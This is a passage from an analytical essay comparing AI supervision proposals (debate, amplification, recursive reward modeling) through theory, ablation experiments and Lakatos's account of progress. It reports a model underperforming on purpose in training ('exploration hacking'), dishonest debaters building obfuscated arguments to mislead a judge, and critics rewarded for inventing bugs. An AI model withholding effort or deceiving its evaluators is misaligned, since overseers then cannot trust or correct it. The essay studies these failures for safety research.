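All these results are about what a perfectly trained model could get a judge to confirm. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, from November 2026, argues that this is the wrong foundation, because training may not find a winning strategy for the honest side even if one exists. It also argues that AI's advantage over people probably doesn't lie in raw computation, since even a superhuman machine is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a very hard problem because it has learned which cases occur in nature. On this view, a theory of supervision should describe what models can learn from a judge's verdicts.

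One of the paper's examples has a single yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. The first argument makes the judge give the right answer whatever the opponent replies. With the second, the judge gives whichever answer the opponent's reply supports. Neither debater knows which argument is which. Suppose the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, which happens one time in four. If the opponent agrees, the judge approves the wrong answer every time, and the first debater never has a reason to change. If the opponent always objects, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however long training lasts.

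The usual mathematical objective is to minimise losses in the worst case. Under this objective, going along counts as no worse than objecting, because some opponents beat every reply. A real debater rewarded for winning would probably learn to object, so this example is evidence against the objective more than against debate. A second example is harder to dismiss because, even with a better objective, competing debaters can get half the questions wrong in the worst case, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. The example is artificial, but it challenges the contest between debaters, one of the parts of debate that its supporters have protected.

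Errors by the judge matter more in debate than wrong labels do in standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt. A debater sees only a verdict on the debate. If the best cooperating debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, then k wrong verdicts can cause mistakes in proportion to k times d. In standard online learning, k wrong labels cause roughly k mistakes plus a smaller amount.

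Debate and basic amplification train a model differently. Irving and colleagues noted that amplification gives feedback on each step, while debate gives it on the whole game. Amplification also gives the model an answer to imitate. The two schemes could solve the same problems at the optimum and still need very different amounts of training to get close to it. The learnability paper doesn't analyse amplification, so we don't know how much the amounts of training differ.

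### When a translation counts

Under Hubinger's original list, one commenter found his proofs less convincing than the one for debate. They worked by making the judge simulate a computer, which nobody expects to happen in practice. The proof for debate works by narrowing a disagreement until someone can check it, and that is also why people hope that debate will make real models honest. This suggests a stricter standard than membership of the same class. A translation is good evidence that two proposals are one idea if:

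- it works in both directions;
- it still works when the judge is a black box;
- it doesn't greatly increase what the judge has to read or what the model has to learn;
- it keeps the reason for expecting each scheme to work, including when the models play well but not perfectly.

Hubinger translates amplification into recursive reward modeling but not the reverse, and the translation drops the assumption that evaluating work is easier than doing it. So it is only weak evidence that the two proposals are the same.

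Debate and amplification translate into each other better. With the same depth limit, they solve the same problems, and both can do so with a black-box judge. But their training signals differ, and the equivalence applies to optimal play. Their shared mathematical structure makes it reasonable to try a theoretical idea from one on the other, but it isn't enough to treat an experiment on one as an experiment on both.

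The best case for two proposals being the same idea is recursive reward modeling and debate, which the revised list puts in different rows. If the helper in recursive reward modeling is rewarded for finding an objection that defeats the agent's proposal, and the agent is rewarded when its proposal survives, the two are playing a two-move debate. Leike and colleagues also suggested training all the agents together, perhaps as copies of one model playing against itself, which removes the most obvious remaining difference. The two names refer to the same scheme in that version, but the translation doesn't apply when the helpers have other jobs.

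## Fourth comparison: ask whether they would fail together

A funder choosing between two agendas cares whether both could fail for the same reason, but may not care whether one translates into the other. In his 2018 exchange with Leike, Christiano said that debate and amplification would probably both work or both fail. He found this encouraging, because when two approaches lead to the same research questions, those questions look more worth answering. But if he is right, funding both would do little to spread risk.

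The translations don't establish his claim, because they assume optimal play, which real systems won't achieve. To justify the claim, someone would have to name a fact about people or models that would make both proposals fail, and then show that this fact accounts for most of the doubt about each.

### What a second agenda adds

Suppose, purely for illustration, that debate and amplification each have a 30% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance that at least one works is 51%. If they are really the same bet, it is 30%. For cases in between, let ρ be the correlation, which is 0 for independent bets and 1 for bets that always succeed or fail together. Then

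P(both work) = 0.3 × 0.3 + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.09 + 0.21ρ

P(at least one works) = 0.3 + 0.3 − P(both work) = 0.51 − 0.21ρ.

At a correlation of 0.8, the chance that at least one agenda works is about 34%. The second agenda adds only about 4 percentage points to that chance, compared with 21 if the two were independent. If amplification fails, debate's chance of working drops from 30% to 6%.

A shared assumption doesn't always produce a correlation that high. Suppose both proposals need human judges to be good enough, which has a 35% chance of being true. If the judges are good enough, each proposal has an 86% chance of overcoming its separate difficulties. Each still has about a 30% chance overall, and the correlation is 0.8. Now suppose the judges have a 60% chance of being good enough, and each proposal then has a 50% chance. Each again has a 30% chance overall, but the correlation is only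 about 0.29 and the chance that at least one works is 45%, so "both or neither" is no longer a good description.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to safeguards that a developer uses together. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, independently of each other, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%, and nine of them add no protection. The reasoning also applies to Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving helped launch in 2026 to pursue a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail". At least one bet is much more likely to succeed if they would fail for different reasons.

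### Two shortcuts through one calculation

Irving has suggested viewing amplification and debate as shortcuts through an enormous calculation, which helps locate the risk they share. In principle, a developer could have people check every branch of an argument, but that would take far too long, so debate follows one disputed path and amplification trains a model to predict the result. Either method could fail because the full calculation, or something close to it, gives a bad answer, or because training produces a model that doesn't match the calculation.

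The first worry applies to both proposals, because neither shortcut can be relied on to improve on a bad calculation. The second worry depends on how the developer trains the model, and the proposals differ most on this. Christiano's claim is therefore most plausible if the main risk is in the calculation, especially in the people whose judgements go into it.

The table applies this test to particular failures. "Fails" means that the proposal, in its basic 2018 form, would probably give a wrong result without warning. Bold marks the cells where a proposal fares differently from others in its row. Most of these judgments are based on argument, since few experiments have tested them.

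| What goes wrong | Reward modeling | Recursive reward modeling | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge has a systematic bias | Fails | Fails, unless a helper exposes the bias | Fails | **May survive** if an opponent exposes the bias |
| The judge is far from familiar cases | Fails | Fails | **Less exposed** if each question stays small and ordinary | Fails, and a debater may steer the judge there |
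| A long argument has a flaw that no model can locate | Fails | Fails | Fails, but **nobody gains by hiding the flaw** | Fails |
| A model could find the flaw, but the judge wouldn't think to ask | Fails | **Works** if a helper's job is to find objections | Fails | **Works** |
| The problem doesn't split into checkable steps | **Works** if the judge can evaluate the outcome | **Works** if helpers can assess the outcome | Fails | Fails |
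| Models don't try to win or help | Fails | Fails | Fails, but **poor imitation is measurable** | Fails |

### Judges who are wrong in the same direction

If the mathematician judging the long proof wrongly believes he can always swap the order of two limits, a thousand copies of him checking every line would all accept a proof containing this mistake. Debate has a slight advantage because an opponent could show him a counterexample simple enough to work through by hand. In amplification, he would see one only if he thought to ask for it.

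Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a partial remedy for debate. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. Bob, who attacks Alice's claim, may therefore change the judge's answers to any set of questions up to that fraction. Alice can win only if her argument survives whatever he changes. If ε is 1%, a conclusion that depends on one doubtful judgement will fail, but one with plenty of independent support should survive.

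A 1% error rate depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards those questions. Basic amplification is less exposed to this, because the judge writes the questions and has no reason to pick the ones he gets wrong. Wei Dai asked how anyone could determine ε for questions with no known answers. The reply was that more time and expertise would sometimes give better answers to compare against. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until the method stopped being useful and then lower it a little, so the safety margin would depend on how much usefulness they were willing to give up.

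Dai had raised a broader objection to DeepMind's reward modeling agenda in 2018. He argued that people are known to behave safely only in a narrow range of situations, and that a very intelligent AI could change a user's surroundings so quickly that the user's judgement stopped making sense. Leike agreed that the problem was important, saying that anyone who puts a person in the loop has to be confident that the person will notice when their judgement is unreliable and ask for help or defer to some other process. But he considered the problem outside the scope of the agenda, which dealt with one agent and one user because his team thought that was the hardest technical part.

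Dai didn't accept the division. He asked readers to imagine that the user is an AI whose values make sense only in familiar cases and are partly random elsewhere. An agent that faithfully pursued those values in unfamiliar cases would count as aligned under a simple definition, though few people would want to call it that. The objection applies to every proposal that relies on human judgement. Amplification might be least affected, since "does Lemma 3 follow from Lemma 2?" can remain an ordinary question even when the proof is strange.

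### An experiment on confirmation bias

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how people judge a system that they know is right most of the time. In their first study, 192 participants each got four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they guessed, discussed it with a language model, and answered again. When asked directly, the model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

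The discussions raised accuracy from roughly 55% to 71%, but participants would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both options, which is close to a one-round debate, but this produced no significant overall benefit. In an exploratory analysis, these participants were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most.

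The second study gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, along with GPT-4's answers and about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to investigate when checking its answer. This resembles the assisted evaluation that recursive reward modeling depends on. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

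Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI assistant had outperformed both the assistant and unaided people. On the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy will stop helping once models can correctly answer every question their judges can.

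This is decent evidence that deference to a usually correct system threatens several proposals at once. It doesn't fully test any of them, because nobody trained the models to debate or assist, and the judges were not experts. The participants also knew which answer the system preferred. A debate can hide that preference from the judge, which may be one of its more useful features.

### A flaw that neither side can find

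The shared failure with the most direct bearing on Christiano's claim is the **obfuscated arguments problem**, which Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found in debates between people. A dishonest debater gives a long argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither can say where. A variation on one of their examples uses a number N, hundreds of digits long, that is the product of two large primes:

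1. Both debaters run a quick test, which shows that N is not prime without revealing its factors.
2. Alice claims that N is prime anyway. She divides all the possible divisors, up to the square root of N, into 1,000 ranges and says of each range that it contains no divisor. If all 1,000 statements were true, she would be right.
3. One statement is false, because one range contains the smaller prime. Bob knows this but can't tell which range it is. If he had a reliable way of telling, he could use it repeatedly to factor N.
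4. Bob has to challenge one statement, so he guesses. He has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the false one. Otherwise, the debate turns to a true statement and Alice appears to be right.
5. Bob then gives his own long and correct argument that the quick test works. Alice replies that it must contain a mistake, although she can't find it. The judge now has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that there is a flaw somewhere.

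Barnes and Christiano doubted that the example would defeat debate in practice, because Bob might persuade the judge that a flaw in his argument would be easy to find, so that Alice's failure to find one counts in his favour. They had more trouble with physics, where, as far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. These arguments looked much like honest ones. To build one, the debater chooses a substantial claim that would be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, some of the claims are probably false, but the debater doesn't know which.

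As in Li and colleagues' example of the 99 papers, checking at random works well only if many steps would have to be false for the conclusion to be wrong. Here one false step is enough, and 20 checks would have a 2% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments short enough, or robust enough, for this kind of search to succeed. They thought many important decisions could not be justified with such arguments.

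Writing everything out doesn't always solve the problem either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a person can follow is too long for the AI to produce. The debaters can then explore only part of that version, so the problem returns.

Amplification has an equivalent problem. The judge may split a question into smaller ones that the model can't answer reliably, and no one can tell this from a good split without working through the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano therefore described the problem as a possible "quantitative limitation" for both proposals. It also affects recursive reward modeling, since a helper who looks for weaknesses is in Bob's position, and plain reward modeling gives the judge no help.

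Still, a dishonest debater gains by obfuscating, whereas in basic amplification obfuscation would have to happen by accident. It could therefore be much rarer in amplification, but no one has measured how often it occurs there. Irving thinks most later experiments on supervision were too small or shallow to detect obfuscation even in debate, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has worked on a protocol designed to prevent it.

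### Knowledge that doesn't come in steps

Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from seeing many examples. An experienced doctor may be right to be 90% sure that a scan shows a tumour, yet be unable to give a layperson an argument that justifies 90%. Debate and amplification both rely mainly on arguments, so they would work poorly for checking a model whose knowledge comes from examples. Reward modeling can work if the outcome eventually becomes clear, for example from a biopsy.

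Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that alignment work includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In a post about the paper, they warn that recursive reward modeling and debate may both fail on such tasks because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten favourable reviews of a safety plan are worth little more than one if all ten reviewers made the same assumption.

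### Models that hold back

All the proposals also need the model to try its best in training. Buhl and colleagues use the term "exploration hacking" for when a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument because it doesn't want people to know about it, and the debate would look normal to the judge. Their safety argument requires evidence that this isn't happening, and nobody yet knows how to get it. One of their ideas is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further, to see whether the opponent finds strong replies that had been missing.

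In basic amplification, a developer can at least measure how closely the model imitates the answer the judge and the copies produced, but that doesn't show whether the copies did their best on the smaller questions.

### Where the two come apart

In 2018, shortly after the debate paper appeared, Irving wrote that it was too early to distinguish amplification from debate in practice. A reply in the same discussion gave probably the best reason to expect the two to fail differently. Amplification trains the model on whatever smaller questions come up, so training may never reach a deeply buried error that a debater would have steered the debate towards.

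Amplification and debate also handle circular arguments differently. Someone trying to work out 100 + 100 might ask a copy of the model for 2 × 100. That copy might ask another for 100 + 100, which might answer 150. In amplification, nobody notices the circle if each copy sees only its own question. In debate, the judge sees the whole path, so an opponent can point out the circle as long as it fits in the transcript.

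Dung and Mai separate the proposals more sharply. They compared seven methods on seven possible failures, and in their summary table debate and amplification differ on four. They rate debate as vulnerable, and amplification as not, to:

- sudden jumps in AI ability;
- collusion between models;
- tasks where evaluating is no easier than doing;
- "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.

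They write that amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion, which doesn't quite match their table. Correcting those two entries still leaves four differences, but deception replaces collusion as one of them.

But these differences depend heavily on which version of amplification Dung and Mai chose. They assume that a person divides up every task and that the model learns its abilities through amplification instead of pretraining. A developer today would almost certainly start from a pretrained model, which removes their reason for thinking that amplification avoids emergent misalignment. They also acknowledge that some people count debate as a form of amplification, and call their analysis highly exploratory.

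The 2018 discussion shows how other differences could disappear. Dai imagined using amplification to design a strong cipher, which includes trying to break it. He thought the judge would have to be an expert codebreaker to divide up that job, whereas in debate the judge would only have to recognise a successful attack. The reply was that amplification could copy trial and error. The judge asks the model for two attempts, adds a random one and keeps the best of the three. This finds attacks the judge would never have thought of, but it is dangerous in the same way as training on a reward, because it selects whatever looks best to the judge.

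Amplification can also use rewards directly. The model gives two answers, and the judge asks it smaller questions to help decide which is better. The main remaining difference from debate is that the model has to answer each smaller question on its merits, while a debater answers in whatever way helps its side. This change makes amplification better at finding things the judge would miss, but it also gives the model a reason to mislead the judge. A funder backing both proposals would therefore have less protection against both failing together than the 2018 designs offered.

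## Fifth comparison: look at the protocols people actually run

Researchers rarely run a proposal in the form its original paper describes. A long debate, or several rounds of recursive reward modeling, takes a lot of training and a lot of the judges' time, so researchers build the smallest version that might show an effect. Two proposals that differ in their written descriptions can therefore end up being tested with the same experiment.

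Leike's 2018 example, in which a helper looks for the largest weakness in another agent's plan, could serve as such an experiment. A person decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then judges the plan. If the verdict is simply pass or fail, one agent wins whenever the other loses, as in debate. But Leike also listed ways the setup differs from debate: verdicts don't have to be pass or fail, the person is more closely involved, and the agents can do more than write text. An experiment with two language models, an AI judge and a yes-or-no verdict removes all three differences.

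### Critics that fit either proposal

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries by imitating human-written criticisms. Contractors who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws. When a summary's writer had planted a flaw to mislead readers, contractors found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. Saunders and colleagues saw this as a simple case of using AI to help people evaluate AI, an idea common to amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling.

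Saunders and colleagues also explained how the two-step versions of debate and recursive reward modeling differ. In debate, the person judges only the critique, and the answer passes if the critique fails. In recursive reward modeling, the person also judges the answer, with the critique at hand. The critic improved people's own evaluations, which is what recursive reward modeling needs. To approximate debate, they took pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading, and scored each by the most helpful-looking critique the model could write of it. Having the model write more critiques made this method better at picking out the honest summary, but it never did as well as a model that directly predicted whether a person would find fault. Tests of the same critic therefore supported recursive reward modeling but gave a negative result for debate. The negative result is weak evidence, since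 people could judge these summaries fairly well without help and the model that scored the critiques may have favoured nitpicks.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved on to code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, then rated critiques of those programs. The researchers used these ratings to train a critic by reward modeling. On bugs ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the critic's work to human critiques 63% of the time, although the critic also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues call critique only the first step of recursive reward modeling, and they concede that a single critique may be much weaker than a debate. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, because testing this would have been too expensive.

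That critic was rewarded based on ratings from contractors, who were instructed to favour accurate critiques without nitpicks. A critic in a debate is rewarded when the judge rejects the answer, so it gains from inventing a bug whenever the judge believes the bug is real. The two critics could write identical comments on a program despite having learned from very different incentives.

Debate studies now often use this short form too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use "debate" to mean one solution followed by one critique, though they reward the critic for defeating the solution.

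### Five pairings of debater and judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests how much of debate's benefit comes from the first critique. It uses 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles about patterns in grids, all with answers a computer can check. A proposer solves the problem, and a critic says whether it agrees. Both then argue over two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

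They scored the judges by macro-F1, which punishes a judge for approving everything. For correct solutions, F1 is

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the correct solutions the judge approved, FP the wrong ones it approved and FN the correct ones it rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the matching one for wrong solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

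The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking, first under consultancy and then under debate.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
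| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mostly because judges stopped approving wrong solutions. The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with a two-part condition. The critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both parts held in the first three pairings and neither held in the last two, so the experiment can't show which part matters more. Elasky and colleagues present the condition as a hypothesis, which seems right for a pattern found in five cases.

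In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, which is close to what recursive reward modeling assumes. In two pairings this didn't help the judge, because the judge could already check about as well as the critic. A helper therefore has to be better at evaluating than the judge it helps, even when evaluation is easier than the task. Consistent with this, when Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first row with a model as strong as the debaters, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge did much better without a critic.

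They then removed the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response. This made no measurable difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. A second consultant did not provide the same benefit as the critic. They tried adding one only in the two Qwen pairings, where it made no clear difference to the stronger judge and made the weaker judge worse.

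### Removing the defining feature

Machine learning researchers call this sort of experiment an ablation. They take out one part of a system, keep the rest the same and see what changes. It gives a simple test for anyone comparing proposals: **if removing the feature that defines a proposal leaves the result unchanged, the experiment tests only what the proposal shares with others.**

Debate uses rebuttals to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check, so they are a good candidate for a defining feature. Elasky and colleagues' experiment already lacked some other candidates, since the critic could agree with the proposer, both sides could win, and neither had been trained to win. The remaining setup fits Leike's example of a plan and its weakness as well as it fits debate. The result is good evidence that an independent critique can help a weak judge, but it isn't a reason for a funder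 to prefer debate to recursive reward modeling.

Other proposals need other ablations:

| Proposal | Feature to remove | What to run instead |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The exchange that narrows the dispute | One answer and one critique |
| Debate | The reward for winning | The same critic, with a reward for accurate criticism |
| Recursive reward modeling | The helper's training on its own job | An equally capable model without that training |
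| Amplification | Splitting up the question | The same number of copies, each answering the whole question |

McAleese and colleagues ran something close to the third ablation and found that the feature did matter. Their trained critic missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did when simply asked for a critique. They estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to match it. This is evidence for one part of recursive reward modeling, the training of helpers, but not for the recursion, because nobody in the study used the critic to train the next model.

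An unchanged result can mislead because the experiment may be too small to detect a difference, so it helps to know how large a difference it could have missed. For the two pairings where debate didn't help, Elasky and colleagues could rule out only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points. Their finding about rebuttals is stronger because the individual verdicts matched.

A feature may also make no difference because the task doesn't need it. In a programming problem, the critic can name an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through it. If a critic tells our mathematician that Lemma 23.8 is false, he may not know how to check, and would need the later turns to reach a step he can follow. Removing rebuttals might therefore make a large difference in a debate about a long proof, even though it made none here.

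Ablations can also show that an effect has an ordinary cause. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) is about panels of models that vote on whether an answer is right, discuss it and vote again. It reports that in a version with six models, the share of unanimous votes rose from 55% to 95% after one round. In the main experiment, asking each model to reconsider without showing it anything from the others produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. Also showing it the others' votes but not their arguments brought this to about 92%, so the arguments themselves contributed little. Accuracy hardly changed, so the panel became unanimous even when it was wrong.

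### What tests without training leave out

A supporter of debate can reply that these ablations don't test Irving and colleagues' theory, which is about what models learn when they compete to win, because Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models. During training, a critic that expects a rebuttal may learn not to bluff, and a proposer that expects a critic may learn to avoid weak arguments. Rebuttals could then be valuable in training even if deleting them from a finished transcript never changed a verdict.

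This is a good objection, and Elasky and colleagues accept it. They limit their claim about rebuttals to labelling answers and say that their experiment can't detect benefits in training. Kenton and colleagues also found some evidence for the objection. In their preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) likewise considers debate promising as a training method, but says that stopping debaters from exploiting the judge remains an open problem.

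The objection limits what anyone can conclude from the missing effect of rebuttals, but Elasky and colleagues' gains still aren't evidence for debate in particular. To get such evidence, researchers would have to run the ablation during training. They could train two critics from the same starting model, rewarding one when the judge rejects the answer and the other when its criticism is accurate, and then compare the solvers trained against them. If the solvers were equally honest and capable, the contest would have added nothing on that task. If the solver trained against the first critic were clearly better, the result would support debate but not recursive reward modeling.

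### Two protocols meant to improve on debate

In market making, one model predicts the judge's opinion and another earns a reward for shifting the prediction. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version with two copies of the same model. One copy, the market maker, answers a yes-or-no question with a probability and its reasons. The other, the trader, writes one sentence meant to move that probability as far as possible. The market maker then answers again, and this continues until its last three probabilities are within 0.2 of each other or it has answered ten times.

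Accuracy for Qwen models rose by an average of 6 to 10 points over the market maker's first answer, depending on the benchmark. GPT and Llama models mostly gained about 1 or 2 points, with larger gains on a test of common misconceptions and small losses on questions about justice. Gho and colleagues also say that market making beat debate by up to 8%, but they give no table of results for that comparison, so the claim is hard to assess.

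The experiment lacks the defining feature of market making. The market maker answers the question itself, so there is no judge whose conclusion it has to predict, and the trader is not rewarded for moving the probability. The market maker gives an answer, the trader gives a one-sentence critique, and they repeat this several times. The obvious ablation is to let the market maker reconsider without hearing from the trader. Reconsidering alone might account for a good part of the gain, given how large its effect was in the panel experiment.

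*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest with cooperation. Two advisers who disagree look for the crux, meaning the premise or step that divides them. In each round, either adviser may keep its answer or adopt the other's. In the version of debate used for comparison, both advisers had to defend their first answers to the end. The test used 620 difficult exam questions on which exactly one adviser was right. The weak judges reached 62.1% accuracy with the cooperative method, which was ahead in 10 of 12 conditions, and 49.2% with debate.

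Choosing between the two advisers at random would score 50%, so debate barely helped these judges. Judges who saw each adviser's separate arguments, with no discussion, scored 57.0%. But always taking the stronger adviser's first answer would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the cooperative method. Cooperation beat the stronger adviser's first answers for one pair of advisers, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 (67.6% against 64.9%), but did worse for the other, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (56.5% against 64.4%).

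The ablation test here would be to remove the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the advisers reached agreement on nearly every question, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Using that answer without a judge would have given almost the same result. The experiment therefore shows how well two models can settle a disagreement, but provides very little evidence about whether a weak judge can supervise them.

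These studies also use the name "debate" for different protocols. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer, which makes their debate in one respect closer to Jiang and colleagues' cooperative method than to the version of debate Jiang and colleagues compared it with. A reader comparing the two papers might conclude that debate works in one and fails in the other, even though they tested different protocols.

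In theory, debate relies on an opponent with a reason to expose a lie, while the cooperative method relies on advisers that try to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues assume that their advisers generally follow instructions, and they say that a fundamentally dishonest model would be a problem for both methods. To find out whether the difference matters in practice, researchers would have to train one adviser to mislead and see which method exposes it more often.

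## What counts as progress for a supervision method

Once a funder knows which results belong to a proposal, they can ask whether it is making progress. To judge progress, Lakatos looked at what researchers learn when they change a theory after a failure. Counting successes isn't enough, because researchers can usually find some task on which a method helps and explain why it failed on the others.

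### New predictions, some of them correct

Lakatos gave his fullest account in a 1970 collection, Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He considered a series of theories in which scientists make each theory by changing the last one to deal with an awkward result. The series is theoretically progressive if each theory predicts something new that its predecessor did not. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. Lakatos called a series progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating if it doesn't. Anyone can check the first condition by working out what the new theory implies. Checking the second requires observations, which may take a very long time.

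Edmond Halley watched part of a comet's path, worked out its orbit from Newton's mechanics, and predicted its return. The comet came back about 76 years after that sighting, much as he had predicted. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrialised society. When it happened in Russia, they found an explanation, but Lakatos thought such explanations never led them to a correct prediction of anything else.

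A prediction is new only if neither rival programmes nor common sense already lead people to expect it. Someone who believes that all swans are white makes no progress by finding another white one. Similarly, a team that has shown a gain from debate on one set of programming problems adds little by showing it on a similar set. And if most researchers would expect any second opinion to help a judge just as much, the gain is no reason to prefer debate.

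Lakatos also borrowed a warning from the psychologist Paul Meehl that better measurements make theories harder to confirm in physics but easier to confirm in psychology. Physicists often predict a number, while psychologists often predict only that two groups will differ. A large enough study will find some difference between almost any two groups. "Debate will beat the baseline" is the psychologists' kind of prediction. Suppose two methods each get about 70% of answers right, on separate sets of questions. With 100 questions each, a gain must be about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance. With 10,000 each, 1.3 points is enough. A team should therefore say how large a gain it expects.

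### Facts that went into the theory

Lakatos's first definition of a new fact was too strict because it excluded facts that were already known. Astronomers had known for decades about a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that Newtonian theory could not explain. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, but under Lakatos's definition, Einstein's programme would have got no credit for this. Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact should count if the scientist had not designed the theory to explain it. Mercury's orbit would then count, because Einstein had been working on other problems.

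Carrier, in *On Novel Facts* (1988), quotes a shorter version from the philosopher John Worrall: "one can't use the same fact twice", once to build a theory and again to support it. Machine learning researchers follow a rule like this when they train a model on some data and test it on the rest, but they are less careful with explanations. For example, Elasky and colleagues' two-part condition for when debate helps fits all five of their pairings of debater and judge. Because they arrived at it by looking at those pairings, it would gain support only if it correctly predicted the result for a new one.

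A drawback of Zahar's rule is that credit depends on how someone arrived at an idea. Carrier illustrates the problem with Antoine Lavoisier's theory of combustion. Some historians think the theory grew out of his interest in how substances release gas, and others think it grew out of the puzzle of why metals gain weight when heated. On the first account, the weight gain can support the theory but the release of gas can't, and on the second the reverse is true. Carrier proposes ignoring biography and asking whether a hypothesis explains at least one further, independent fact that the rival theory gets wrong or doesn't cover. This test suits supervision methods better, because a reader can apply it without knowing which experiments a team tried and never published.

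### Three kinds of patch

Philosophers call a change ad hoc when its only purpose is to rescue a theory. Lakatos distinguished three kinds, which another of his examples helps illustrate. A thread that should break under anything heavier than one pound holds a two-pound weight.

- Somebody says that it must be a "superthread", and that superthreads never break. This predicts nothing new. A debate team does the same if it decides that a judge who picked the wrong side wasn't really competent.
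- Somebody says that the thread was damp, and that damp threads are stronger. This predicts that a dry one will break. If dry threads hold too, the change is ad hoc in Lakatos's second sense, because none of its new predictions came true. "The judge was tired" is a similar excuse, and a rested judge would put it to the test.
- Somebody tries one adjustment after another until the numbers fit. The result may even predict something correctly, but the adjustments have no connection with each other or with any plan. Lakatos thought much of the social psychology of his day was like this. A team that rewrites the judge's instructions forty times and keeps the best version is doing something similar.

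*Moving Too Fast* proposes a different test. A hypothesis is ad hoc if scientists adopt it because of contrary evidence, even though it doesn't follow from the theory's core, its auxiliary assumptions and the evidence taken together. This seems too strict for design work. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie doesn't entail that a debate should have six turns instead of four, but a team that switches to six after a failure may have a good reason to do so and may learn something from the change.

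### A scoring sheet

The same ideas apply to supervision methods, with a new version of the method in place of a new theory. The claim to test is that the method produces trustworthy behaviour under stated conditions.

| What to look at | Sign of progress | Sign of degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of success | The team stated it before the test | The team changed it after a failure |
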